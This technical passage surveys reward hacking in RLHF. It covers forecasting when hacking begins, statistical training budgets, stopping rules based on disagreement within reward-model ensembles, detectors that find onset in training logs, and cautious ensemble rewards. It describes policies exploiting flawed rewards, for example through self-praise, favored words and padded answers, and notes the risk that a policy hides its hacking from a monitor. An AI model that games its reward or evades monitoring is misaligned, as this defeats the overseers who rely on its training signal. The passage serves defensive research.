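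The simulator then updates the probabilities. It stores the probabilities of correct and hacking responses as log-odds relative to "neither" and records how far training has shifted them. If Δ is the shift for one behavior on one prompt, then

new Δ = Δ + η (A Δ + B)

where η follows the learning rate, and A and B depend on all the responses drawn in that step. A strengthens or weakens a shift that training has already produced. B adds a new shift, so a hack on one prompt can make hacks more likely on prompts that weren't in the batch. The full version also smooths the updates over successive steps.

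The team fitted the simulator by choosing the parameters behind A and B that made the behavior recorded at each step of the reference runs most likely. For a new recipe, they keep these parameters, start from the new policy's measured probabilities and simulate training 100 times with different random draws, which produces a distribution of onsets.

### How good the forecasts were

The main test used ten reference runs of the smaller model, all under one recipe, to predict the larger model's results under eight recipes. The team ran the larger model ten times under each recipe, with different random seeds. For comparison, they randomly split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five, used one group to predict the other, and repeated this 100 times.

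| | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss for the 20th percentile | 0.079 | 0.083 |

One trial run is weak evidence of when the next will fail, because chance has a large effect. Five real runs of exactly the right recipe missed the median of five others by almost a quarter on average, and by 45% for the recipe that left the most hackable prompts until last.

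The simulator predicted the median better than five real runs did for six of the eight recipes. For another, which used a lower learning rate, both methods had zero error. Runs that never reach onset count as reaching it at the last step, so hacking probably never took over under that recipe. Without this recipe, the average errors rise to 12.9% and 26.9%.

The 20th percentile matters more than the median for a cautious budget, and the simulator was only slightly more accurate there, doing better on four recipes and worse on three. The loss in the table counts an overestimate four times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so a loss of 0.079 corresponds to a forecast about 10% too late or 39% too early.

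The simulator's clearest advantage is that it takes less compute. Its ten reference runs took about 133 GPU hours, while a single run of the larger model took about 49. This let Deng and colleagues screen many orderings of the same prompts. They trained on four orderings with late predicted onsets, and the real onsets came 96.6% later on average than under four standard orderings. Starting with the easiest problems, a common practice, brought onset earlier than many alternatives. The team suspects this is because the hard problems come last, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks.

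These forecasts covered exploits that the team had planted and could detect, on prompts from the same pool as the reference runs. The flaws of a learned reward model are usually unknown, and nobody can label the reference runs without a way to recognize hacks. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) attempts a forecast for a closer case, in which language models act as judges and supply the reward. It also relies on known exploits, in 14 families, and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy used them so rarely that the researchers first had to train it on examples containing them. Such examples made up about a quarter of the preliminary training data in the main runs. An exploit took hold in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems. When the researchers seeded two exploits at shares of only 3% to 3.8%, the exploits took hold earlier than predicted from the main runs, so a budget based on that prediction could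 have allowed too much training.

### From a distribution of onsets to a budget

The median onset would make a poor budget, because half of all runs reach onset before it. With a budget at the 20th percentile, which *SimHack* treats as the conservative estimate, one run in five still reaches onset before the budget runs out. Even a run that stops just before onset may already be producing hacks in 40% of its responses. A developer can avoid such a high rate by choosing a lower threshold, such as 5% hacks, and recording when each trial run crosses it.

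To find out how many trials are needed to show that a budget is safe, count a run as a failure if it crosses the threshold before the budget ends. Suppose 5% of all runs fail. Then n independent runs all succeed with probability 0.95ⁿ, and if the true failure rate is higher, such a lucky streak is even less likely. To claim with 95% confidence that at most 5% of runs fail, the developer needs enough runs to make the probability of the streak 5% or less:

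0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4

That takes 59 runs without a failure. The same calculation gives the number for other failure rates.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Runs needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Deng and colleagues had ten runs for each recipe in the main test. Ten runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26%. If one run fails, a developer can't ignore it and keep going until 59 others succeed. A plan that allows for one failure needs 93 runs.

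The developer can also use the 59 runs to set the budget, by letting every run continue until it crosses the threshold and choosing a budget just below the earliest crossing. Let t be the step by which 5% of all possible runs have crossed. The budget can reach t only if all 59 trial runs crossed the threshold after step t, and the probability of that is again at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

For the larger model in *SimHack*, 59 runs would take about 2,900 GPU hours, and few developers could repeat a full-scale training run that often. Simulated runs can't replace real ones, because if the simulator places the 5th percentile 30% too late, running thousands of simulations only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. With only a few real trials, a developer can't establish a low failure rate by counting failures. The developer can instead set the budget well below the earliest failure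 or use a detector to watch for onset during the run.

The same calculation works for gradual overoptimization if a trial counts as a failure when gold reward peaks before the budget ends. In both cases, the trials have to vary everything that will vary in the planned run. If all 59 use the same reward model, the result applies only to that reward model.

### Changes that void the certificate

A new reward model voids the certificate even if it seems as good as the old one. Gao and colleagues expected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand the same amount of optimization, but found only weak evidence of this. Aouad and colleagues' rule is that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the only change is more data of the same kind, developers can use this rule to choose where to begin measuring.

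Small changes in prompt wording can matter too. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models of about 7 and 8 billion parameters were trained with a prompt that described a loophole in the tests, and they exploited it almost every time. When the researchers removed the description at test time, the hacking almost disappeared without further training. A developer who checked those models with the shorter prompt would have missed the problem. The gold measurements used to set a budget should therefore include the exact wording used in training.

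Repairing a loophole also requires new trials, even though it improves the reward. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, an exploit that took over a run crowded out the others, so each run revealed only one or two. Trials that ended in one exploit give little evidence of when the next would have appeared, so the repaired run may go wrong earlier or later than those trials did.

| Change since the trials | What to do with the budget |
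|---|---|
| Only the random seed | Keep it, with its stated failure rate |
| Strength of the KL penalty | Keep a limit in nats provisionally, and check it |
| Policy size, with the same separate reward model | Keep a limit in nats provisionally, and check it; discard a limit in steps |
| Optimization method, type of penalty or learning rate | Measure again |
| Reward model or its training data | Measure again |
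| Prompts, their wording or order, or responses per prompt | Measure again, or forecast the onset if the exploits are known |
| A repaired loophole | Measure again |

To check a provisional budget, the developer can train with the new settings up to half the limit, measure gold reward at a few checkpoints and compare the results with the trial curve. A clear difference voids the certificate, but agreement is weaker evidence, because an exploit that appears suddenly in the second half of the run would not show up in the first half.

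## Stopping when reward models disagree

Under a fixed budget, training continues until the budget runs out, even if the policy discovers an exploit that none of the trials produced. A runtime signal is measured during the run itself, and the most common proposal is disagreement within an ensemble, or group, of reward models. Reward models trained on similar comparisons make similar predictions for responses like those in the data. Nothing forces them to agree on unfamiliar responses, so the spread of their scores should grow as optimization pushes the policy toward them. Low disagreement doesn't prove that the reward is right, though, since all the models may make the same mistake.

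### Building the signal

The developer needs several reward models that fit the comparisons about equally well but score other outputs differently. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) started each one from a copy of the same pretrained language model, replaced the final layer with a random one and fine-tuned the whole network. They also flipped a coin for each comparison and each model to decide whether the comparison counted twice or not at all, so every model learned from a different half of the data. Pretraining a separate language model for each reward model takes more compute, but *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which such ensembles performed better.

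The scores also need a common scale, because one model's scores for a prompt could all be 5 points higher than another's without any real disagreement. To remove these offsets, the developer can draw several responses to each prompt from the starting policy and compute model i's average score on them, mᵢ(x), and the standard deviation sᵢ of its scores around these averages. The standardized score is

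zᵢ(x, y) = ( rᵢ(x, y) − mᵢ(x) ) / sᵢ

At each check during training, the current policy answers a fixed set of prompts and every reward model scores the answers. If z̄ is the mean of the standardized scores for one response, two common measures of disagreement are

variance = average over the models of (zᵢ − z̄)²

gap = z̄ − (lowest zᵢ)

If three reward models give a response scores of 0, 1.5 and 1.5, the mean is 1, the variance is 0.5, and the gap between the mean and the lowest score is 1. Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 2 have the same mean and variance, but a gap of only 0.5. The gap is larger when one model scores a response well below the others, as happens when an exploit raises the scores of all but one model. The variance doesn't distinguish this case from one in which a single model scores the response well above the others.

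The signal is the average disagreement across responses. The developer first computes it on several fresh batches from the starting policy to establish its usual size and how much it varies by chance. If the standard deviation across responses is about as large as the mean, a batch of 400 measures the mean to within about 5%. An exploit in its early stages can still be hard to see in the average. If 2% of responses have ten times the usual disagreement, the average rises by only 18%, so it helps to track a high percentile too, such as the 99th.

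The reward models have to stay fixed during the run, as they did in Coste and colleagues' experiments. If the developer retrains them on new comparisons, their disagreement changes even when the policy doesn't, and the baseline is no longer valid.

### Cheaper estimates

Scoring each response with five large reward models takes five times the memory and computation of scoring it with one. Ahmed and colleagues reduced this by putting three final layers, or heads, on one shared network, which produces three scores in a single pass. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter policies against the lowest of the three scores and used a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Gold reward was about the same as with three separate reward models. This supports using the lowest score as a reward, but they did not test whether disagreement between the heads gives a timely warning. Because the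 heads share the same internal representation of a response, they can't disagree about anything it leaves out.

Low-rank adapters allow more variety among the reward models. The original weights stay frozen, and each reward model adds its own small correction, the product of two narrow matrices, to some of the weight matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, the correction has about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* that this saves memory but not much time, because each adapter needs its own training and its own pass over every response.

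Their alternative needs only one reward model. Just before its final layer, a reward model represents a prompt and response as a list of d numbers, the embedding e(x, y), and the final layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. The uncertainty estimate measures how well the comparison data cover the direction of a new embedding:

U(x, y) = b √( e(x, y)ᵀ M⁻¹ e(x, y) )

M = λI + sum of e eᵀ over all responses in the comparison data

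Here I is the identity matrix, λ is a positive constant that makes M invertible, and b sets the overall scale. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, λ is 1, and the data contain 99 responses with embedding (1, 0) and 3 with embedding (0, 1). M then has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new response at (1, 0) has uncertainty b√(1/100) = 0.1b, and one at (0, 1) has b√(1/4) = 0.5b, five times as much. The developer computes M⁻¹ once, before training. After that, computing each response's uncertainty takes about d² multiplications, or 17 million for d = 4,096, which is negligible compared with running the reward model.

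Assuming an infinitely wide network, Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the error in the reward is at most U plus a constant. U covers mistakes in the final layer's weights, while the constant must cover any mistakes in the embedding. M also counts each response separately, even though a comparison only gives information about how two responses differ. If every response in the data consists of full sentences, the comparisons give no information about the value of full sentences, yet M treats that feature as thoroughly covered. Building M from the differences between paired responses would suit comparison data better.

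Another approach is to look for responses unlike anything the starting policy wrote. *InfoRM* (2024) trains a reward model to keep only the information about a response that helps predict preferences, then clusters the current policy's responses in this compressed representation. For each cluster, it multiplies the distance from the center to the nearest response from the starting policy by the number of responses in the cluster. The sum of these products is an index of how far the policy has strayed. In a run against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Because the index grows with the number of responses, every check has to use the same number. *InfoRM* also gives an early-stopping algorithm based on the index, but reports that the index reacts with some delay. In ordinary reward models, outliers were only weakly related to overoptimization.

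Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the clusters with a statistical test. If z is the compressed representation of a response, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the starting policy's responses, the squared distance is

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

For normally distributed representations, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so each response gets a p-value. The signal is the share of responses with a p-value below 0.01, and Miao and colleagues propose using it for early stopping, among other things. An unchanged policy should have about 10 such outliers in 1,000 responses, give or take 3. A policy can also produce outliers because it has learned something useful. Miao and colleagues report that this is rare in their representation, and that normal responses stay close to the starting policy's responses while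 hacked ones are far from them. GPT-4 labeled the hacked responses, so the result depends partly on the accuracy of its labels.

### Turning the signal into a rule

A stopping rule needs a schedule of checks, a threshold, and a decision about what to do after an alarm. The interval between checks should be short compared with the time an exploit takes to spread. Checking every 50 steps would have missed the entire change in Wu and Tang's programming runs. Zhang and colleagues logged samples every 10 steps in runs of 1,500 steps.

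Averaging the last few checks or waiting for several alarms in a row reduces noise, but both delay the stop and can cause missed stops, as in the *EvalStop* simulation. The delay also affects which checkpoint to go back to. Suppose a developer checks every 10 steps, averages the latest three checks, and halts after two alarms in a row, at steps 410 and 420. The first alarm used the checks at 390, 400 and 410, so the trouble may have begun by step 390. The last checkpoint before that is at step 380. Because disagreement can rise well before or after the gold peak, measuring gold reward at steps 380 and 420 and at one earlier checkpoint would help the developer choose between them.

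Choosing the threshold is the hardest part. Almost any policy that learns something moves away from the starting policy, and some extra disagreement comes with the improvement. With large batches, even a small, harmless rise will cross a threshold set at three standard deviations above the baseline. Comparison with the baseline shows only that disagreement has changed. To find out how much disagreement goes with falling quality, the developer needs trial runs with gold measurements, just as for a fixed budget.

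The advantage of using a signal only for stopping, rather than including it in the reward, is that training doesn't push the policy to lower it. *SimHack* cites work by Baker and colleagues on the danger that a policy learns to hide its hacking from a monitor that contributes to the reward. The advantage shrinks if the developer keeps restarting the run with new settings until the signal no longer triggers a stop, because this selects for policies that don't trigger it.

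### False alarms from repeated checks

A threshold that rarely gives a false alarm at one check can easily give one over a whole run. If a healthy run has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 checks is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

Bringing this down to 5% requires a chance of about 0.05% at each check. Thresholds that strict delay real alarms, and they are hard to set because they depend on the rarest values of the signal.

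Waiting for two alarms in a row reduces the 63% to about 1% if the checks are independent. But consecutive checkpoints are nearly the same policy, so a high reading at one check makes a high reading at the next more likely. If an alarm has a 50% chance of recurring at the following check, this rule still halts about 22% of healthy runs.

Sequential testing offers a method that stays valid however often the developer looks. It works like a bet against the claim that the run is healthy. Choose a threshold that a healthy run exceeds at no more than 10% of checks, and start with a stake of 1. At each check, multiply the stake by 4 if the signal exceeds the threshold and by 2/3 if it doesn't. When the chance of exceeding it is 10%, the average multiplier is

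0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1

so the stake doesn't grow on average while the run is healthy. The rule is to stop when the stake reaches 20.

A healthy run has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering this rule, even with unlimited checks. If we set the stake aside as soon as it reaches 20, its average value still can't exceed 1. The runs that reach 20 contribute at least 20 times their probability to that average, so their probability is at most 1/20. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939.

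A single stake is slow to reach 20 when problems start late in a run, because every quiet check shrinks it. After 50 quiet checks, reaching 20 would take 17 alarms in a row. For a run of 100 checks, the developer can instead divide the initial stake into 100 equal parts and start betting with one more part at each check. The total still averages at most 1 in a healthy run, so the 5% limit holds, but five alarms in a row are enough to reach 20 after 50 quiet checks.

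The guarantee requires that, whatever has happened so far in a healthy run, the chance of exceeding the threshold at the next check is at most 10%. The checks don't have to be independent. A changing policy can easily break this condition. Even if only 10% of the starting policy's batches exceed the threshold, every batch may exceed it 500 steps later, when the policy has improved and moved to new kinds of responses. The stake then grows quickly and stops a healthy run. Fresh prompts and samples at each check make consecutive readings less similar, but the policy still carries over from one check to the next.

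Treating a whole run as one observation is safer. In each of several trial runs, the developer measures gold reward, finds the gold peak and records the highest value the signal reached before it. The threshold is the largest of these values. If the new run resembles the n trials, its highest value before the gold peak is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 runs, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 1/(n + 1). With nineteen trials, the chance of a false stop is at most 5%, regardless of the number of checks or how they depend on each other. The calculation doesn't limit missed stops, so the developer has to check for those by counting how many trials crossed the threshold soon after their peak.

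### Whether disagreement tracks error

Gleave and Irving tested whether the members of an ensemble disagree more on the comparisons the ensemble gets wrong. They trained one reward model on a full set of human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions. For each pair of summaries, they compared the ensemble's error with the variance among its members' predicted probabilities that the first summary is preferred.

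The rank correlation between variance and error was weak, at 0.25 with three models and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Giving each model different data made no significant difference. When choosing which comparisons to label, picking the pairs on which the models disagreed most was no better after 4,096 labels than picking at random. Gleave and Irving suspect that the models were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Based on the slow improvement with ensemble size, they estimate that thousands of models might be sufficient.

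Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the weak result may be specific to summarization, since their own data contained more open-ended questions. But they examined how well the predicted probabilities matched the labels, not whether disagreement identifies the errors.

Two differences make the result less discouraging for a stopping rule. Stopping depends on the average disagreement over hundreds of responses, which can shift clearly even when disagreement is a poor guide to any single response. The summaries also came from a fixed dataset, whereas a policy under optimization may produce far stranger text. Disagreement could be more informative on that text, or less so if the policy finds responses that every reward model scores too highly.

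Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty while running PPO without a KL penalty on a dialogue dataset and on Reddit summaries. The proxy was a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the gold standard was a 13-billion-parameter one. The last-layer estimate rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. The disagreement within an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models followed the gap less closely, and on the summaries it did not rise steadily with the gap. Using five of these models didn't fix the problem. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the last-layer estimate because that estimate came from the same reward model that the policy was exploiting.

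A signal that rises with the gap between proxy and gold reward doesn't necessarily show when to stop. The signal and the gap both tend to grow during training, so they would correlate even if the signal didn't change distinctively near the gold peak. The gap can also widen while gold reward is still improving, if proxy reward improves faster. A useful test would fix a threshold in advance, apply it to new runs, and count the false and missed stops.

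No published experiment appears to have used ensemble disagreement to decide when to stop training. Experiments with ensembles, including those of Coste and colleagues and Ahmed and colleagues, mostly use the extra models to make the reward more cautious and let training continue. Zhang and colleagues came closest to a stopping rule. For policies trained with their own method, they selected a final checkpoint with high proxy reward on held-out prompts and no continuous increase in uncertainty. But they didn't define a continuous increase, and their training method already took uncertainty into account.

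### Detecting onset from training logs

Better evidence on timing comes from research on a different kind of detector. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested language models that search training records for signs of hacking. None of these detectors uses an ensemble of reward models, so the results don't show whether disagreement works as a stopping signal.

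In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a language model acts as judge and scores each response against a written list of criteria. Wang and colleagues built a judge with a known flaw:

proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

where the clean score comes from an ordinary judge, and b is 1 if a second judge finds a particular feature in the response and 0 otherwise. The feature was a set of favored words, a fixed format, a friendly closing phrase, or praise of the response itself. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, once with each feature. Hacking took hold in six of the eight runs.

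Wang and colleagues define onset using two measurements. One is the average difference between proxy reward and clean score, which equals half the share of responses that earned the bonus. The other is the share of top-scoring responses in which a text-matching rule finds the shortcut. They smoothed both over five steps and, for each of 12 combinations of thresholds, looked for the first step at which both measurements reached their thresholds. The thresholds were 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 for the difference, and 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% for the share of top-scoring responses with the shortcut. The onset is the most frequent of the 12 resulting steps, and the earliest and latest form a range around it.

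A difference of 0.08 means that 16% of responses earned the bonus, so this onset comes at an earlier stage of hacking than in *SimHack*, where half must be hacks. It also doesn't require the clean score to fall, so it may not coincide with the gold peak.

Onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. It came sooner for features that tended to accompany good answers in the first 60 steps, probably because training reinforced them along with those answers. On the instruction tasks, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, and its onset was the latest. The odds of the favored words were slightly higher in successful responses, and their onset came at step 116.

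The detectors had access to the prompts, the responses, the criteria and in most cases the proxy reward, but not the clean score or the bonus. The main detector was an agent that could sample responses from any step, run calculations on them and narrow down the point of change. The other two were Claude Code (a general coding agent) and a simple monitor that read the model's reasoning and answers for three examples at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The table gives each detector's estimate of the onset step, with Qwen3.5-plus as the underlying language model for all three.

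| Run | Onset (range) | Specialized agent | Claude Code | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| Instructions, favored words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| Health, favored words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | no alarm |
| Health, closing phrase | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | no alarm |
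| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | no alarm |

The specialized agent was inside the range in four runs and 5 or 6 steps early in the other two. The simple monitor missed half of the runs and was 146 steps early in one. Also giving it the proxy reward didn't help. Claude Code's results varied with the language model behind it. With Claude Opus, it placed the onset of the format run 180 steps too early, and with Claude Haiku, it was 302 steps early on the self-praise run for health questions. Repeated readings of the same run typically varied by about 8 steps for the specialized agent and about 160 for the simple monitor.

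These figures are estimates, made after training ended, of when hacking began, not of when an alarm would have sounded. The specialized agent identified the shortcut by comparing early responses with late ones, then searched backward for its first appearance. A detector running live at step 478 wouldn't have the later responses that make the shortcut obvious. In five of the six runs, the shortcut became at least 40% more common within 100 steps of onset, so a live detector might notice it fairly soon, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure the delay. They also left the two runs without hacking out of the detector test, so the rate of false stops is unknown.

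## Penalizing uncertain rewards instead of stopping

Stopping a run ends training on every prompt, even if the reward models disagree about only a few kinds of response. A penalty instead lowers the reward of responses on which the models disagree, so the policy can keep learning where they agree.

### Two cautious rewards

Coste and colleagues tested two ways of combining the scores r₁, …, r_k of an ensemble into one cautious reward. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score:

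R(x, y) = lowest rᵢ(x, y)

Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

R(x, y) = mean − λ × variance

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the variance is the same as in the previous section.

Suppose there are five reward models and λ = 0.5. If all five score a response at 2, the variance is 0 and the reward is 2. Another response exploits a flaw in one model, which scores it at 5, while the other four score it at 2. Its mean is 2.6 and its variance is (2.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/5 = 1.44, so its reward is 2.6 − 0.5 × 1.44 = 1.88, lower than the first response's. Training on the mean alone would have favored the exploit. If the reward were the minimum score, the two responses would tie, so training would neither favor nor discourage the exploit.

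| Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.6 | 2 | 1.88 |
| −1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.4 | −1 | 0.68 |
| 14, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 6.8 | 5 | 0.32 |

The third row shows a drawback of using the minimum. A single model that wrongly scores a good response low can keep the policy from learning it, and Coste and colleagues warn that this much caution can reduce performance. The last row shows a problem with the variance penalty. All five models score this response above the first one, yet its reward is far lower, because the variance grows with the square of the disagreement. For the same reason, the right value of λ depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the developer has to halve λ to keep the same ranking of responses.

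### The penalty as a soft stop

Suppose the policy gradually strengthens an exploit that raises one model's score by δ and leaves the other scores unchanged and equal. The mean rises by δ/k and the variance by δ²(k − 1)/k², so the reward changes by

δ/k − λ δ² (k − 1)/k²

With five models and λ = 0.5 this is 0.2δ − 0.08δ². The change is positive at first, peaks at 0.125 when δ = 1.25, and turns negative beyond δ = 2.5. Training therefore encourages the exploit up to 1.25 points and discourages anything stronger. In general, progress ends where a small further gain in mean reward equals λ times the added variance. The penalty acts as a soft stop without a threshold or an alarm. If the reward also contains a KL penalty, the gain in mean reward must offset the increase in that penalty too, so the policy settles sooner.

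The more models an exploit works on, the later the soft stop takes effect. If the exploit raises four of the five scores by δ, the reward changes by 0.8δ − 0.08δ², which peaks at δ = 5 instead of 1.25. Using the minimum score still blocks this exploit completely. If the exploit raises all five scores equally, the variance stays at zero and neither objective limits it.

A soft stop also doesn't end the run. The developer keeps paying for training steps after progress has ended, and can't tell from the reward that it has.

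### How strong the penalty should be

The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are all versions of one formula, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show. They treat the true reward of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p, which an ensemble approximates by giving each score equal probability. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a more pessimistic distribution Q, but pays β for every nat of KL divergence between Q and p. The cautious reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

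R = lowest value, over all Q, of [ average of r under Q + β KL(Q ‖ p) ]

= −β log( average of exp(−r/β) under p )

If β is very large, any change to p costs too much and R is the mean. As β approaches 0, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. If p is a normal distribution, the formula works out to exactly

R = mean − variance/(2β)

which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

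The variance penalty and the exact formula can favor different responses because five scores do not form a normal distribution. With β = 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, the exact formula gives the scores 5, 2, 2, 2, 2 a reward of 2.21. The unanimous response gets only 2, so the exploit wins. The exact formula treats the high score as a one-in-five chance that the response deserves a 5. The variance penalty gives 1.88, which is lower than any of the five scores, and Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's scores can justify such a value. But the excess caution is useful if the aim is to keep a policy from exploiting a single faulty model.

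Hahami and colleagues propose taking β from the KL penalty already in the reward, so that λ needs no tuning. They concede that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal. Coste and colleagues got good results with a KL penalty of 0.01. The proposal would then set λ to 50, a hundred times the value they found best for best-of-n. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, so nobody has shown that the policy can still improve under such a strong penalty.

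They also calculate how poorly a small ensemble measures variance. For normally distributed scores, the typical relative error with k models is √(2/(k − 1)), which is 71% for five models. Reducing it to 20% takes 51 models. These errors do more harm in a penalty than random noise would, because training can move the policy toward responses whose uncertainty the ensemble underestimates.

### The experiment of Coste and colleagues

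Coste and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a gold reward model with 7 billion. Most of their proxy reward models had only 44 million. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same comparisons. The members differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training data. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels, roughly the rate at which human labelers disagree.

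With best-of-n, neither cautious objective showed overoptimization up to n = 12,500, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. At the largest n, the ensembles' gold reward exceeded the average for single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

PPO was harder to control. Both cautious objectives reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without a notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. Ensembles of four and five models performed about equally well, and noticeably better than ensembles of three.

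These comparisons use gold reward at the end of the run, which puts a single reward model at a disadvantage when the policy overoptimizes against it. The ensembles' lead would have been smaller if the single-model run had stopped at its gold peak. The team also chose each method's KL penalty in the main PPO comparison by final gold reward, which a developer without gold measurements can't do.

Every run ended at a preset length, so the study tests penalties within a fixed budget, not a stopping rule. Best-of-n went up to n = 12,500, and most PPO runs lasted 3,000 steps, with 6,000 for the largest reward models. In one extension, PPO continued to 10,000 steps with noisy labels and the 0.01 KL penalty, and gold reward under the ensembles stayed close to its maximum. Coste and colleagues conclude that ensembles remove the need for early stopping, but one configuration that also had a KL penalty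 is limited evidence for that. The extra steps barely changed gold reward, so a stopping rule could still have saved computation.

A good gold score didn't guarantee accurate answers, either. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model repeatedly wrote that the airport was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty repeated itself less, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when the airport is south of Seattle and much closer.

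### Later comparisons

A newer experiment gives less support to the cautious objectives. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, trained policies with 1.1 billion parameters for 3,000 PPO steps, again with a KL penalty of 0.01, using ensembles of four reward models that differed by seed. They compared these with their own method, which makes eight copies of some layers of a fine-tuned language model, trains the enlarged model on preference data as a reward model, and then averages the copies' weights to get a single model of the original size. GPT-4.1 nano judged the policies' answers. The best version of the merged model had these results:

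| Ensemble objective | Merged model won | Merged model lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.0% | 17.6% |
| Minimum | 28.3% | 11.5% |
| Mean minus variance penalty | 23.9% | 13.7% |

The plain mean came closest to the merged model, and it beat another version of the merged model, which itself beat both cautious objectives. This comparison between the ensembles is indirect, but it suggests that once a KL penalty is in place, further caution can do more harm than good. The merged model also scored a batch in a quarter of the time the ensemble needed, but it produces only one score, so the developer can't monitor disagreement.

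Zhang and colleagues think that penalizing each response separately is too pessimistic. Their adversarial method looks for a single set of final-layer weights for the reward model that is still plausible given the comparison data and makes the current policy look as bad as possible. It then trains the policy against those weights. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of some reference responses, such as the preferred answers in the dataset. The worst plausible weights reduce the policy's lead over the references by

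b √( gᵀ M⁻¹ g )

which is their uncertainty estimate from the previous section, applied to an average instead of a single response.

In the earlier example, M had 100 and 4 on its diagonal. Two responses with embeddings (0, 1) and (0, −1) then each have an uncertainty of 0.5b, so penalizing them separately subtracts 0.5b from the average reward. But any error in the second weight that overrates one response underrates the other by the same amount, so the errors cancel if the policy gives both equally often. If the reference embeddings also average zero, g is zero and the adversarial penalty disappears.

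In 1,500-step runs without a KL penalty, gold reward fell under ordinary PPO and stayed high under the adversarial method. Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of outputs twice, with the order reversed the second time, and people decided the cases where its two judgments conflicted or it declared a tie.

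| Opponent of the adversarial method | Dialogue, won / lost | Summaries, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| Per-response penalty, same uncertainty estimate | 36% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
| Per-response penalty, ensemble of three smaller models | 43% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |

Much of the adversarial method's advantage on summaries comes from the reference responses. When ordinary PPO also received them, the lead fell from 57 points to 16.

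Zhang and colleagues also noticed that subtracting a penalty can act like a lower learning rate, because it shrinks the reward. They rescaled the penalized reward to its original size to prevent this. Without this correction, a penalized run may avoid overoptimization only because the policy has changed less by the last step, in which case a smaller fixed budget would have done the same.

Another approach leaves the scores unchanged but gives uncertain ones less influence on training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to GRPO, which calculates each response's advantage by comparing its reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. In the paper's example, four responses to a request for a brief tip have an average reward of 9.0. A concise, useful answer scores 8.0 and gets an advantage of −0.15, so training discourages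 it. A padded answer full of buzzwords is mistakenly scored 20.0 and gets +1.66. To reduce the effect of such errors, the paper's reward model predicts a range for each reward, and responses with wide ranges count for less. The paper reports less reward hacking than with standard GRPO on three preference datasets. Its proof that the ranges usually contain the true reward assumes that new responses come from the same distribution as the calibration data, but optimization moves the policy away from that distribution.

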